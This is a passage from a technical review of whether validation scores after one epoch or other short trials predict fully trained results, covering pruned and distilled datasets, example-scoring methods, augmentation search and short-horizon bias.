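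A much smaller subset can still be useful for choosing an architecture. *Dataset Pruning* (2022) trained 720 architectures on all of CIFAR-10 and on four subsets with 100 images per class, or 2% of the training data. One subset was chosen at random, two by existing selection methods, and one by the paper's new method. The architecture that did best on the new method's subset performed almost as well on the full dataset as the best of the 720. The paper also calculated Spearman's coefficient over only the top ten architectures, which is a harder test than ranking all 720.

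### Distilled sets as stand-ins

Distilled datasets predicted the results of full training far worse than real examples did. Shleifer and Prokop used a method that compresses a dataset into one artificial image per class. Training on these images took 3% of the compute of a full run, but the results explained only 3% of the variance in full-run results, with a rank correlation of 0.01.

The network AlexNet could reach 37% accuracy on Imagenette after training on the dataset's ten artificial images, compared with 10% for guessing. But changes that helped on real data, such as raising the learning rate, often reduced accuracy to the level of guessing or made the gradients blow up. The distillation method designs its images to produce large, useful gradients for one particular recipe, so a different configuration scores badly on them even if it is better on real data.

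Synthetic data could still work if it is designed for ranking. *Neural Architecture Search*, the 2023 survey, describes a method called synthetic petri dish, which puts part of a network into a much smaller one, then trains that smaller network on a small synthetic dataset. The method adjusts this data to make architectures rank as they would after full training. Ordinary distillation aims for high accuracy, which does not guarantee that configurations keep their order.

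### Ranking reduced datasets by their first epoch

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored a collection of pruned, sampled or distilled subsets after one epoch and reported how well those scores match the results of full training on the same subsets. The nearest studies either compare whole datasets or compare subsets without using early scores.

Scheidegger, Istrate and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Image Dataset Classification Difficulty Estimation for Predicting Deep-Learning Accuracy*, looked for a quick way to estimate how difficult a new image dataset would be. They trained a small network, which they called a probe net, on each of 13 whole datasets and compared its accuracy with that of ResNet-20 after 100 epochs. The standard probe net has three convolutional layers and needs about a fiftieth of ResNet-20's computation per image. Within five epochs, its accuracy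 predicted ResNet-20's final accuracy with an R² of about 0.95, although the probe net was still improving. Methods that measured class separation without training a network reached an R² of only about 0.3.

The R² of 0.95 across 13 datasets is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that an early score can help choose between two ways of pruning CIFAR-10. The datasets differed widely, from MNIST, on which almost any method exceeds 95% accuracy, to collections with about 100 classes. An early score can separate datasets like these as easily as it separates failed runs from good ones. Subsets of a single dataset have the same classes and the same kind of image, so their final results are usually much closer together.

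### Updates per epoch

A small subset gets fewer weight updates in an epoch than a large one, which makes first-epoch scores hard to compare. With a batch size of 128, the numbers are as follows:

| Training images | Updates in one epoch | Epochs needed for 391 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 391 | 1 |
| 25,000 | 196 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 4.9 |
| 5,000 | 40 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 49 |
| 10 (one per class) | 1 | 391 |

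After one epoch, a network trained on 5,000 images has made about a tenth as many updates as one trained on 50,000. A network trained on a distilled set with one image per class has made a single update. The lower accuracy of a network trained on a reduced set may therefore come from less varied images, fewer updates or both, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

Batch normalization adds another problem for very small subsets. During testing, it uses running averages collected during training. By default, the software library PyTorch replaces 10% of the running average at each update. After 40 updates, only 1.5% of the average comes from its arbitrary starting value. After eight updates, the share is 43%, so a network trained for one epoch on 1,000 images could have poor test accuracy for a reason unrelated to the images.

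One remedy is to compare subsets after equal numbers of updates. For example, a network trained for ten epochs on 5,000 images can be compared with one trained for a single epoch on 50,000, since both take 400 updates. The first network sees each image ten times, so its training loss is no longer comparable with the loss on images seen once. Validation accuracy remains comparable, and it may be more informative than after one epoch on the subset, since overfitting is one of the limits on a small subset's final result. But the trial now takes as much computation as an epoch on the full dataset.

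The right comparison depends on whether the final runs will all last the same number of epochs or the same number of updates. If every final run lasts 100 epochs, training takes 39,100 updates on the full dataset and 4,000 on the 5,000-image subset, and one epoch is 1% of either run. If every final run instead lasts 39,100 updates, one epoch on the subset is only 0.1% of its run, so comparing scores after one epoch would measure the subset ten times earlier in its training.

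Extra updates seem to matter less at the end of training. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues trained image networks on pruned datasets. Accuracy often rose when they gave a pruned dataset as many updates as the full one, but an appendix shows that the gain was small and appeared after 40% to 60% of the extra epochs. If this holds generally, matching updates instead of epochs changes a subset's final result only slightly, even though it changes the first-epoch score a lot. For text, however, repetition can more than make up for a smaller dataset. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that ten epochs on a filtered corpus can beat one epoch on a superset ten times as large.

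Counting epochs can also make a smaller dataset seem to need more training when it needs less. *Q-PhotoNAS* (2026), a search for network designs that run partly on photonic quantum hardware, used 5,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from a smaller collection of digits. On MNIST, the ranking of designs reached a Spearman coefficient of 0.86 after two epochs. On the smaller set, it reached 0.76 after four epochs and 0.95 after five. The researchers conclude that smaller datasets need more epochs for a stable ranking. If the program trained on the whole of each subset, though, five epochs on 1,000 images amount to 5,000 image presentations, half as many as two epochs on MNIST. The two image collections also differ in difficulty, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

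A fixed learning rate creates a similar difficulty even when the subsets are the same size, because it may suit one subset better than another. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* proposes judging each text dataset by how well a model can perform when trained on it with settings tuned for that dataset.

### Subsets of different sizes

Mixing subsets of different sizes can also produce a high correlation that doesn't help in choosing one. Larger subsets usually give higher accuracy both after one epoch and at the end of training, so first-epoch scores can correlate strongly with final results just by reflecting how many images each subset contains, which the researcher already knows.

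Couch, Li and colleagues (2025) provide data in *X-Factor* on how strong this effect could be. They made 2,500 subsets of MNIST, 500 at each of five sizes from 100 to 10,000 images, and trained ten kinds of model on every subset. Each subset had equal numbers of each digit. At each size, 100 subsets were random samples and 400 came from selection rules based on pixel-by-pixel differences between images. Among the random subsets, model type and subset size generally explained more than 98% of the variance in final performance.

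Now imagine an early score that reflects only the size of each random subset and puts subsets of the same size in random order. If larger subsets always finish ahead of smaller ones, the expected Spearman coefficient is

ρ = 1 − (m² − 1) / (n² − 1)

where n is the total number of subsets and m is the number at each size. With 500 random subsets, 100 at each size, this gives 0.96. Someone who can afford to train on 1,000 images and wants to know which 1,000 to use would learn nothing from that score.

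Reversing the order within each size would also barely lower the overall correlation. For example, an early score might put five sizes in the right order but exactly reverse the four subsets within each. Spearman's coefficient would then be −1 within each size but still 0.92 over all 20 subsets.

The solution is to calculate the correlation separately for each size, or to remove the effect of size before pooling. Couch and colleagues removed it by converting every error rate to a Z-score. They subtracted the average error of random subsets with the same size and model, then divided by the standard deviation of those subsets' errors. A Z-score of −2 means an error two standard deviations below that average.

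They used these Z-scores to test whether the same subsets are good for different models. The average R² between pairs of models was 0.82, excluding one very simple model that barely improved with more data. For example, a subset that was unusually good or bad for a random forest tended to be so for ResNet-18 as well. Instead of running a one-epoch trial, it may therefore be possible to train a small model that needs little compute to the end on each subset and rank the subsets by its final accuracy.

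However, the agreement came almost entirely from the subsets made with selection rules. Random subsets of the same size differed so little that the models had almost nothing to agree on. The selection rules also seldom produced a subset better than the best random ones, so much of the agreement is about which subsets are bad. A model that takes little compute to train might therefore be good at rejecting a damaging selection rule but poor at finding the best subset. The result also comes only from MNIST, with at most 10,000 images.

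Couch and colleagues trained their neural networks for at least 50 epochs, so they did not test first-epoch scores. Such scores would have been hard to compare across subset sizes anyway, because with batches of 200 images, an epoch took one update on the smallest subsets and 50 on the largest.

### Scoring single examples early

Some well-known pruning methods do use measurements from early training, but they score individual examples. The best known is EL2N, short for error L2 norm, from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021). For an example x with correct label y, the score is

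EL2N(x) = average of ‖p(x) − y‖

where p(x) is the list of probabilities that a briefly trained network gives to the classes, y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The average is over several networks with different starting weights.

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. If a network gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the error is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and the score is 0.12. If it gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 1.07. High scores therefore mark hard examples. A related score, GraNd, uses the size of each example's gradient.

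The method keeps the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on them. Sorscher and colleagues report that in the original experiments, about ten networks trained for about ten epochs each were enough to choose half of CIFAR-10, or three quarters of CIFAR-100, without losing final test accuracy.

These results show that researchers can identify useful examples early in a network's training, but not that a network's first-epoch accuracy on a subset predicts its final accuracy. The researchers learned how good the chosen half of CIFAR-10 was by training on it to the end. In the same work, EL2N scores from epoch 20 ranked the examples much as forgetting scores from epoch 200 did. A forgetting score counts how often a network gets an example wrong after having got it right. An example's difficulty therefore seems to become clear early, but the value of a subset also depends on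 how its examples work together.

Early scoring also takes more compute than it might seem, because every network has to train on the full dataset. Ten networks trained for ten epochs use 100 full epochs. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) describes this overhead and notes that GraNd needs an additional pass to calculate a gradient for every example. If a normal run lasts 200 epochs, training on half the data saves the equivalent of 100 full epochs, so the first such run only offsets the compute used for scoring. The method saves time when many later runs use the same subset.

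Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025) object in *SubZeroCore* that this defeats much of the purpose of pruning. Their method chooses examples without training a network on the task. It looks for a subset that covers the variety in the dataset and favours regions where examples are dense. It matched methods that need training, and did clearly better when most of the data was removed.

### Small models that choose the data

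A network that takes less compute to train can also do the scoring. In *Selection via Proxy* (2019), Coleman and colleagues used a small model to choose training data for a large one. They removed layers, used a smaller architecture or trained for fewer epochs, which made the small model about ten times faster to train.

The small model had a higher error rate, but it only had to identify which examples were useful. To test whether it could, the researchers compared how networks of different depths ranked the same examples. The rankings from two networks of different depths agreed about as well as those from two runs of the same network, so model size added little disagreement beyond what random seeds cause.

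On CIFAR-10, half of the training images, chosen using a small model, could be removed without reducing the final accuracy of a much larger network. *Selection via Proxy* (2020), a summary by Stanford DAWN, the research project where the work took place, reports that training the small model on all the data, choosing the images and training the large network on them took 2 hours and 23 minutes in total. This was 1.6 times as fast as training the large network on everything, which implies a normal run of about 3 hours and 50 minutes. If training on half the data takes half as long, the small model and the selection took about half an hour.

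This gain is much smaller than the tenfold saving on the small model, because the large network still has to train on the remaining half. Like EL2N, the method does not provide a way to compare finished subsets, so a researcher with one subset chosen with a small model and another chosen with EL2N would still have to train on both to compare them.

### Why easy subsets may lead early

If that researcher compared the two subsets after one epoch, the result would probably favour the one with more easy examples. Easy examples tend to be typical of their class, so even a few dozen updates can teach a network the features they share. Hard examples are unusual or ambiguous, and some have wrong labels. Updates based on them are less consistent with one another, so the network improves more slowly.

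Networks gain less from easy examples later in training. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) reports that networks learn redundant examples quickly and could then ignore most of them without losing performance. Shleifer and Prokop offer a similar explanation for the poor results of their hardest subsets. They suggest that hard examples become useful once a network has learned the dataset's basic features from easy ones, which a network trained only on hard examples cannot do.

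Whether the harder subset eventually gives the lower test error depends on how much data there is. Sorscher and colleagues worked this out for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random points, and a second, the student, learns from those labels. Easy points lie far from the teacher's boundary and hard points lie close to it. When the original dataset had few points per weight, keeping the hardest points gave a higher test error than keeping a random selection, and keeping the easiest was better. When it had many points per weight, keeping the hardest was much better than random selection.

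Easy points show a student roughly where the boundary lies, and hard points refine that position. A student with little data has not yet learned the rough position, so it cannot use the detail in hard points and overfits to them. With plenty of data, it learns the rough position easily and needs the detail. Sorscher and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N and again found that the best examples to keep switched from easy to hard as the amount of data grew. They think earlier pruning studies missed this switch because those studies started with large datasets.

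An experiment in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* fits this account. Leaving out the hardest examples, those with the very highest scores, improved accuracy when the researchers kept only 40% of the data, but not when they kept 50%. An example's value therefore depends on how much data is kept as well as on its score.

Sorscher and colleagues varied the amount of data and trained each network fully, so applying their result to the first epoch means assuming that a network early in training resembles one trained on little data. Both have learned only the rough pattern, but the resemblance may not be exact. If the assumption holds, one-epoch scores would favour easy subsets of any size. This bias would do little harm for small subsets, since the easy subset would probably also score best after full training. For large subsets, it could reverse the ranking. A researcher pruning 50,000 images to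 40,000 would then have more reason to distrust the early leader than one pruning to 1,000.

Pruning can also change the balance between classes, which affects early scores. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning strongly increased class imbalance, because some classes contain more hard examples than others. They therefore kept at least half as many images in every class as equal pruning would have kept. Without such a rule, a network may score badly after one epoch because it has trained on very few images from some classes, and more epochs could partly correct this.

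## Ranking data augmentations after one epoch

Data augmentation randomly alters training images each time a network trains on them, for example by flipping, cropping, slightly rotating or recolouring them, while keeping their labels the same. The network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice, which makes it harder to memorize the training set and usually raises final accuracy. But altered images are harder to learn from at first, so the first epoch is a poor time to judge an augmentation. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, one-epoch scores predicted 20-epoch accuracy well on one dataset and not at all on two others.

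### Why searches use short trials

Someone designing an augmentation has to decide which operations to use, in what order, how strongly and how often. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) searched a space of about 10³² policies. Each policy had five pairs of operations, and the program picked one pair at random for each image in each batch. The search tried about 15,000 policies and took 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, even though each trial used a small network and only 4,000 images.

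Each trial lasted 120 epochs because networks needed more than 80 to 100 epochs to benefit fully from all five pairs. Each image goes through only one pair per epoch. Cubuk and colleagues also found that, for a fixed training time, more epochs on fewer images worked better than fewer epochs on more images. Each trial processed 480,000 images, about as many as ten epochs on all of CIFAR-10.

Later searches used much shorter trials. In *From Brute Force to Semantic Insight*, Shrestha, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) scored 6,000 augmentation programs on CIFAR-10 after one epoch each because they had limited time and computing resources. They later estimated that this takes about 72 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 1,440 for 20 epochs each.

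### One-epoch scores and 20-epoch accuracy

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, by the same three researchers, then tested how well such scores predict the results of longer training. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on CIFAR-10. For each of these four pairings of network and dataset, they scored 6,000 brute-force programs. Each program applied one, two or three operations with random settings, then resized the image to 64 by 64 pixels. This gave 24,000 scored programs, including the 6,000 from the earlier study and counting the CIFAR-10 programs once for each network.

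The language models OlympicCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also each wrote ten programs per dataset. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on pairs of programs in which the second had the higher one-epoch score. Each fine-tuned model wrote 270 more programs. For comparison, the researchers included three published augmentation methods and a control without augmentation.

The researchers scored every program after one epoch of training at a constant learning rate of 0.01. They then took the ten highest-scoring programs from each of the five sources (brute force and the four versions of the language models) and retrained them from scratch for 20 epochs, lowering the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve. After they removed duplicates, this took 169 runs. The fixed methods added 12, for a total of 181 runs and 80.7 GPU-hours.

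| Setting | Programs | Range of one-epoch accuracy, % | Spearman correlation with 20-epoch accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet | 41 | 52.4–90.6 | 0.756 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 43 | 20.0–52.7 | 0.470 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 42 | 3.5–26.0 | 0.024 | −0.28 to 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 43 | 35.0–61.2 | −0.024 | −0.32 to 0.28 |

The intervals for the last two settings rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. One-epoch rankings may have been more predictive on SVHN because networks learn most of that task in the first epoch. The best one-epoch score on SVHN was 90.6% and the best 20-epoch accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 61.2% and 88.8% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet.

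The correlations also pool programs from five sources, which could hide a relationship within each source. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, brute-force programs had the highest average one-epoch score but the lowest average accuracy after 20 epochs. Such a difference between sources lowers the overall correlation even if the score ranks programs from the same source fairly well. The researchers did not report correlations for each source, and ten programs per source would be too few to estimate them reliably.

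Some of the language models' advantage may come from higher image resolution rather than better augmentation. Brute-force programs always produced 64-by-64 images, while the language models could write programs that used other sizes, and their fine-tuning data included programs that resized images to 256 pixels.

### The control for a narrow range of scores

The researchers used one-epoch scores to choose which programs to retrain, so the retrained programs may have had similar scores. That narrow range could have produced the near-zero correlations, as in the five-run example earlier.

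To check, they compared the one-epoch scores of ResNet and MobileNetV2 on the same 6,000 CIFAR-10 programs. The correlation was 0.853 for all the programs and 0.816 for those whose ResNet scores fell between 35.0% and 61.2%, the range of the retrained programs. The correlation can therefore remain strong within that range.

This control has two weaknesses. One-epoch scores agree more easily with each other than with 20-epoch results. The restriction also removed few programs, keeping 5,548 of the 6,000, whereas the 43 retrained programs were concentrated near the top of the range. A better test would retrain programs from across the whole range of scores.

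### The first and tenth epochs of the full run

The researchers also recorded accuracy after every epoch of the 20-epoch runs, so they could compare the separate one-epoch run with the first epoch of the full run. The table gives the correlation of each reading with 20-epoch accuracy, for ResNet:

| Dataset | Separate one-epoch run | Epoch 1 of the full run | Epoch 10 of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
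| CIFAR-10 | −0.024 | −0.243 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.024 | −0.046 | 0.835 |
| SVHN | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.882 |

The learning rates in the first two columns are almost the same, because the cosine schedule lowers the rate by only 0.6% in its first epoch. The main difference is that a measurement from the full run comes from the same random choices as the final result. This should raise the correlation, but at epoch one it did not. Unlucky seeds are therefore probably not the main reason for the failure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Instead, the order of the programs seems to change during training.

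By epoch ten, the correlations were high on all three datasets. They probably overstate how well a separate ten-epoch run would predict final performance, because such a run would not share the full run's seed and schedule. Ten-epoch trials would also use ten times as much compute as one-epoch trials, or about 720 GPU-hours for 6,000 programs on CIFAR-10.

### Why the best of 6,000 scores is often too high

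Choosing the highest of many imperfect scores favours candidates whose scores are too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size when both true values and errors follow normal distributions. In a simplified form, with independent errors,

expected overstatement = κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

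where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values and e is that of the errors. The multiplier κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. It is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.8 for 270 and 3.7 for 6,000.

Suppose that s and e are both one point. On average, the candidate with the highest score then compares with the average candidate as follows, in points:

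| Candidates | Lead in score | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 270 | 4.02 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 6,000 | 5.26 | 2.63 | 2.63 |

The winner among 6,000 programs has the most exaggerated score, but it is also truly better than the winner among ten. Even if one-epoch scores had no relationship with final accuracy, the winner would on average do as well as a program picked at random. It would do worse only if the highest one-epoch scores tended to go with lower final accuracy. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) covers this case, in which a search improves validation results while true performance gets worse.

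Real overstatements can be smaller than such formulas suggest. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured a selection bias of 0.27 accuracy points, while a simple formula gave an upper bound of 1.30. One reason is that all the candidates used the same test examples, so an unusually easy set would raise every score without affecting the choice. Some of the gap also exists because the two figures measure slightly different things.

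### How the brute-force programs fell back

Brute force had the highest one-epoch score on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but after 20 epochs it ranked fifth of nine methods on CIFAR-10 and third on CIFAR-100. The table shows each method's best one-epoch score and best 20-epoch accuracy, which may come from different programs. TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image.

| Method | Programs tried | CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | CIFAR-10, 20 epochs | CIFAR-100, 1 epoch | CIFAR-100, 20 epochs |
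|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 6,000 | 61.2 | 81.2 | 26.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.7 | 88.8 | 24.6 | 49.1 |
| OlympicCoder, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.0 | 86.3 | 24.5 | 48.7 |
| No augmentation | 1 | 58.3 | 76.6 | 23.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen | 10 | 51.4 | 81.4 | 16.5 | 58.3 |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 47.1 | 87.3 | 16.3 | 54.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 46.7 | 80.4 | 15.2 | 48.1 |
| AutoAugment | 1 | 40.8 | 75.4 | 13.7 | 41.8 |
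| RandAugment | 1 | 35.5 | 71.5 | 11.9 | 39.7 |

The brute-force program with the highest one-epoch score on CIFAR-10 used posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels. Posterizing is unlikely to be the best augmentation. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) measured the average effect of adding each of 14 operations to a random set, and posterizing was the worst, lowering validation accuracy by 0.3 points.

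That program scored 2.9 points above the control without augmentation, but luck could explain most of the lead. If one-epoch accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the luckiest of 270 equally good programs would score about 2.8 points above their average. Some programs also had several chances to get a lucky score, because many of the 6,000 files differed only in their random seed values. Shrestha and colleagues kept 2,361 programs after removing duplicates to prepare data for fine-tuning.

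The one-point figure is a guess, but Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found variation of a similar order. Jordan trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several lengths, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.56 points after four epochs and 0.19 after 16. The best and worst four-epoch runs were 6.6 points apart.

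Jordan also found that short runs that did unusually well on half of the test images tended to do well on the other half. Those networks really were better because of their seeds, so retraining with the same settings and new seeds would not reproduce the advantage. Averaging over several seeds reduces this error, but a larger validation set does not remove it.

One-epoch scores also seem to favour weak augmentation. Among the brute-force programs on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 52.6% with one operation and 44.0% with three. The control without augmentation beat TrivialAugment by 11.6 points after one epoch but trailed it by 3.8 points after 20. A search that picks the highest one-epoch scores will therefore tend to reject strong augmentations, even if it averages over many seeds.

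The researchers attribute the language models' success partly to the fact that they wrote few programs, which gave the search fewer overrated candidates to choose from. But a small number alone should not produce better programs, unless high one-epoch scores are actively misleading. The unmodified language models also avoided selection, since each wrote only ten programs and all ten were retrained. Their programs may have been better on average, or have used larger images.

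To help separate these explanations, the researchers could retrain ten of the 6,000 brute-force programs, chosen at random, and compare them with the ten highest scorers and the ten from a language model. If the random ten beat the highest scorers, the selection rule would be at fault. If they did no better, the brute-force programs themselves would be the more likely problem. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run this control, which would take about 2.4 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 at a median of 14.4 minutes per run.

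Every 20-epoch accuracy also comes from a single run, and all runs used the same seed. Seed noise is unlikely to explain the 7.6-point gap between brute force and the best language-model program on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the best language-model program beat AutoAugment by only 1.1 points, a gap the researchers consider too small to distinguish from chance.

Twenty epochs may also be too few to judge strong augmentation. AutoAugment and RandAugment both finished below the control without augmentation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the much longer training used in the *RandAugment* paper, both raised a large network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.1% with standard flips and shifts to about 97.3%. The 20-epoch result is therefore also an early score, and nobody has tested whether it predicts how these augmentations rank after 200 epochs.

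### Small proxies and augmentation strength

Earlier work showed that tuning augmentation strength on a small proxy task can give the wrong setting. For *RandAugment*, Cubuk and colleagues trained networks of seven widths on CIFAR-10, varied the strength of the image distortion, and averaged 20 runs per setting. Wider networks did best with stronger distortion. The best strength also rose with the number of training images, which is surprising because small datasets are easier to overfit. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortion leaves too little useful signal in a small dataset.

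A search that uses a small network or a reduced dataset tends to choose distortions that are too weak for the full task. RandAugment has only two parameters to tune, the number of operations applied to each image and a single strength for all of them, so a researcher can try a few combinations directly on the full network and dataset.

Using a small proxy sometimes lost little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RandAugment did no better than AutoAugment, whose policy came from a small network and 4,000 images. With larger networks on ImageNet, RandAugment was 0.6 points more accurate, for both EfficientNet-B5 and EfficientNet-B7. These trials ran for many epochs, so they show the effect of shrinking the network or dataset, not of stopping after one epoch. Both shortcuts probably favor augmentation that is too weak.

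Tian, Lin and colleagues (2020) give more direct evidence about shorter trials in *Improving Auto-Augment via Augmentation-Wise Weight Sharing*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs and used augmentation only in the first or last part of training. For the same number of augmented epochs, augmenting at the end always gave higher accuracy than augmenting at the start. They also found that the ranking of augmentation policies changed considerably during training.

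To solve this, they tested policies late in training instead of early. They trained one network for 200 epochs with a random mix of operations, then continued from those weights for ten epochs with each candidate policy. For 500 policies, this takes 200 + 500 × 10 = 5,200 epochs, which is about ten times as many as one-epoch screening but a small fraction of 500 full runs. It also measures each policy when augmentation matters most.

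### When a search guided by early scores improves

Fine-tuning a language model on high-scoring programs makes the search depend even more on the early score. In *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search*, Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) analysed a similar loop, in which a model writes network designs and is fine-tuned on the new ones that score above a threshold. They proved that the average quality of the designs does not fall from one round to the next, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the number of designs grows. The proof assumes that fine-tuning preserves the higher average quality of the selected designs, which they cannot currently verify for their fine-tuning method.

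Quality in this theorem means validation accuracy after the first epoch. The result therefore guarantees better one-epoch scores, not better fully trained networks. A separate formula addresses the connection between the two. It defines a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, as the variance of final accuracy divided by the variance of the difference between final and one-epoch accuracy. The predicted correlations are

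Pearson: r = 1 / √(1 + 1/SNR)

Spearman: ρ = (6/π) · arcsin(r/2)

An SNR of 1 gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.69, and an SNR of 0.011 gives 0.10. Adhikari and colleagues recommend checking that the signal is much larger than the noise before trusting a ranking. They tested the formula on designs from three language models, each trained for 50 epochs:

| Language model | Designs | SNR | Predicted Spearman | Observed Spearman |
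|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16 | 0.330 | 0.48 | 0.926 |
| Qwen | 15 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek | 12 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.495 |

The formula predicted too low a correlation in all three cases. It assumes that one-epoch accuracy equals final accuracy plus random error unrelated to final accuracy, which is rarely true. If every network had exactly half its final accuracy after one epoch, the one-epoch ranking would match the final ranking perfectly, but the formula would give a correlation of 0.89.

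The highest correlation may also partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, because the Mistral designs came from three of them.

The augmentation experiments agree better with the theorem than with the formula. Fine-tuning raised the best one-epoch score for both language models on all three datasets, by 7 to 18 points, although some of that gain comes from choosing among 270 programs instead of ten. Average accuracy after 20 epochs rose for both models on SVHN, where one-epoch scores were informative. It rose for neither model on CIFAR-100, where one-epoch scores were uninformative. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear, because one-epoch scores had no detectable relationship with 20-epoch accuracy, yet the fine-tuned Qwen model wrote the best program.

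## Why early rankings reverse later in training

Strong augmentation lowers a network's early scores but often raises its final accuracy. A high learning rate, a long warm-up or a large network can have the same effect, so a search based on first-epoch scores tends to reject all of them. Other candidates lead after one epoch but finish badly, for example because they later memorize wrong labels.

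### Short-horizon bias

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied programs that tune the learning rate based on the loss a few steps ahead. The programs set rates far too low for a full run, an effect the paper calls short-horizon bias.

A problem with only two weights, x₁ and x₂, is enough to produce it. Suppose the loss is

L = ½(x₁² + 0.01·x₂²)

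so that it is steep in the direction of x₁ and almost flat in the direction of x₂. Training starts from x₁² = 1 and x₂² = 100, and each weight contributes 0.5 to the loss. The gradient for x₁ has a random error with a variance of 1, like the error from using small batches, while the gradient for x₂ is exact. With learning rate η, one step changes the expected squares as follows:

x₁² → (1 − η)²·x₁² + η²

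x₂² → (1 − 0.01η)²·x₂²

The η² at the end of the first line is the noise each step adds. At a learning rate of 0.1, x₁² settles at about 0.05, but x₂ shrinks by only 0.1% per step. At a rate of 1, every step replaces x₁ with fresh noise, so x₁² stays at 1 on average, while x₂ shrinks by 1% per step.

The table compares a run at a constant rate of 0.1 with a run at a rate of 1 that drops to 0.1 for the last 10 of its 500 steps. It splits each expected loss into the parts due to x₁ and x₂.

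| Step | Constant 0.1: x₁ + x₂ | Constant 0.1: loss | 1, then 0.1: x₁ + x₂ | 1, then 0.1: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.084 + 0.490 | 0.574 | 0.500 + 0.409 | 0.909 |
| 490 | 0.026 + 0.188 | 0.214 | 0.500 + 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 500 | 0.026 + 0.184 | 0.210 | 0.084 + 0.000 | 0.084 |

The run with the high learning rate is behind after 10 steps and after 490, but it finishes well ahead. It makes progress on x₂ from the start, though noise in x₁ hides that progress until the learning rate falls.

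A longer trial would therefore not have helped here unless it included the drop in the learning rate, but a short cooldown would have. If the researcher copies the high-rate run after 10 steps and trains the copy for 10 more at a rate of 0.1, its loss falls to 0.485. The run that used 0.1 throughout has a loss of 0.514 after the same 20 steps, so the ranking already matches the final one, though the lead is small.

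Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a noisy problem with 1,000 weights. Low learning rates gave the lowest loss after a fixed number of steps, but higher rates did better when those steps were followed by 50 more with a falling rate. Over 250 steps, a greedy schedule, which chose the best rate and momentum for the next step, ended with an expected loss of 63.86. The best constant settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. That schedule kept the rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it.

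The effect depended on the noise and the difference in steepness. In the two-weight example, the rate of 1 would already lead after 10 steps if there were no noise, by 0.41 to 0.55.

Real networks behaved similarly. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues fitted learning-rate schedules to minimize the training loss of a small network after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. When they trained for 20,000 steps, the schedule fitted to 100 steps gave a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule fitted to 20,000. The differences in test error were smaller, but even the 1,000-step schedule was noticeably worse than the longer ones. The shortest schedule was fitted to about one epoch of the example at the start of this report, which has 98 steps per epoch.

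### Learning-rate decay

The same problem affects comparisons between optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Loss curves sometimes crossed more than once while the learning rate was falling. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) suggests that this happens because an optimizer that tolerates a high learning rate can lead while the rate is high, and another can gain more once it falls.

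Wen and colleagues recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training, which is safe but rules out an early score. Using a schedule called warmup-stable-decay requires less compute. It holds the learning rate constant for most of the run, so the researcher can copy the run at any point and lower the rate on the copy to see how good the network would be if training ended there.

The copy still needs enough prior training. In *Budgeted Training*, lowering the learning rate to zero improved the ranking of architectures in ten-epoch runs but not in one-epoch runs.

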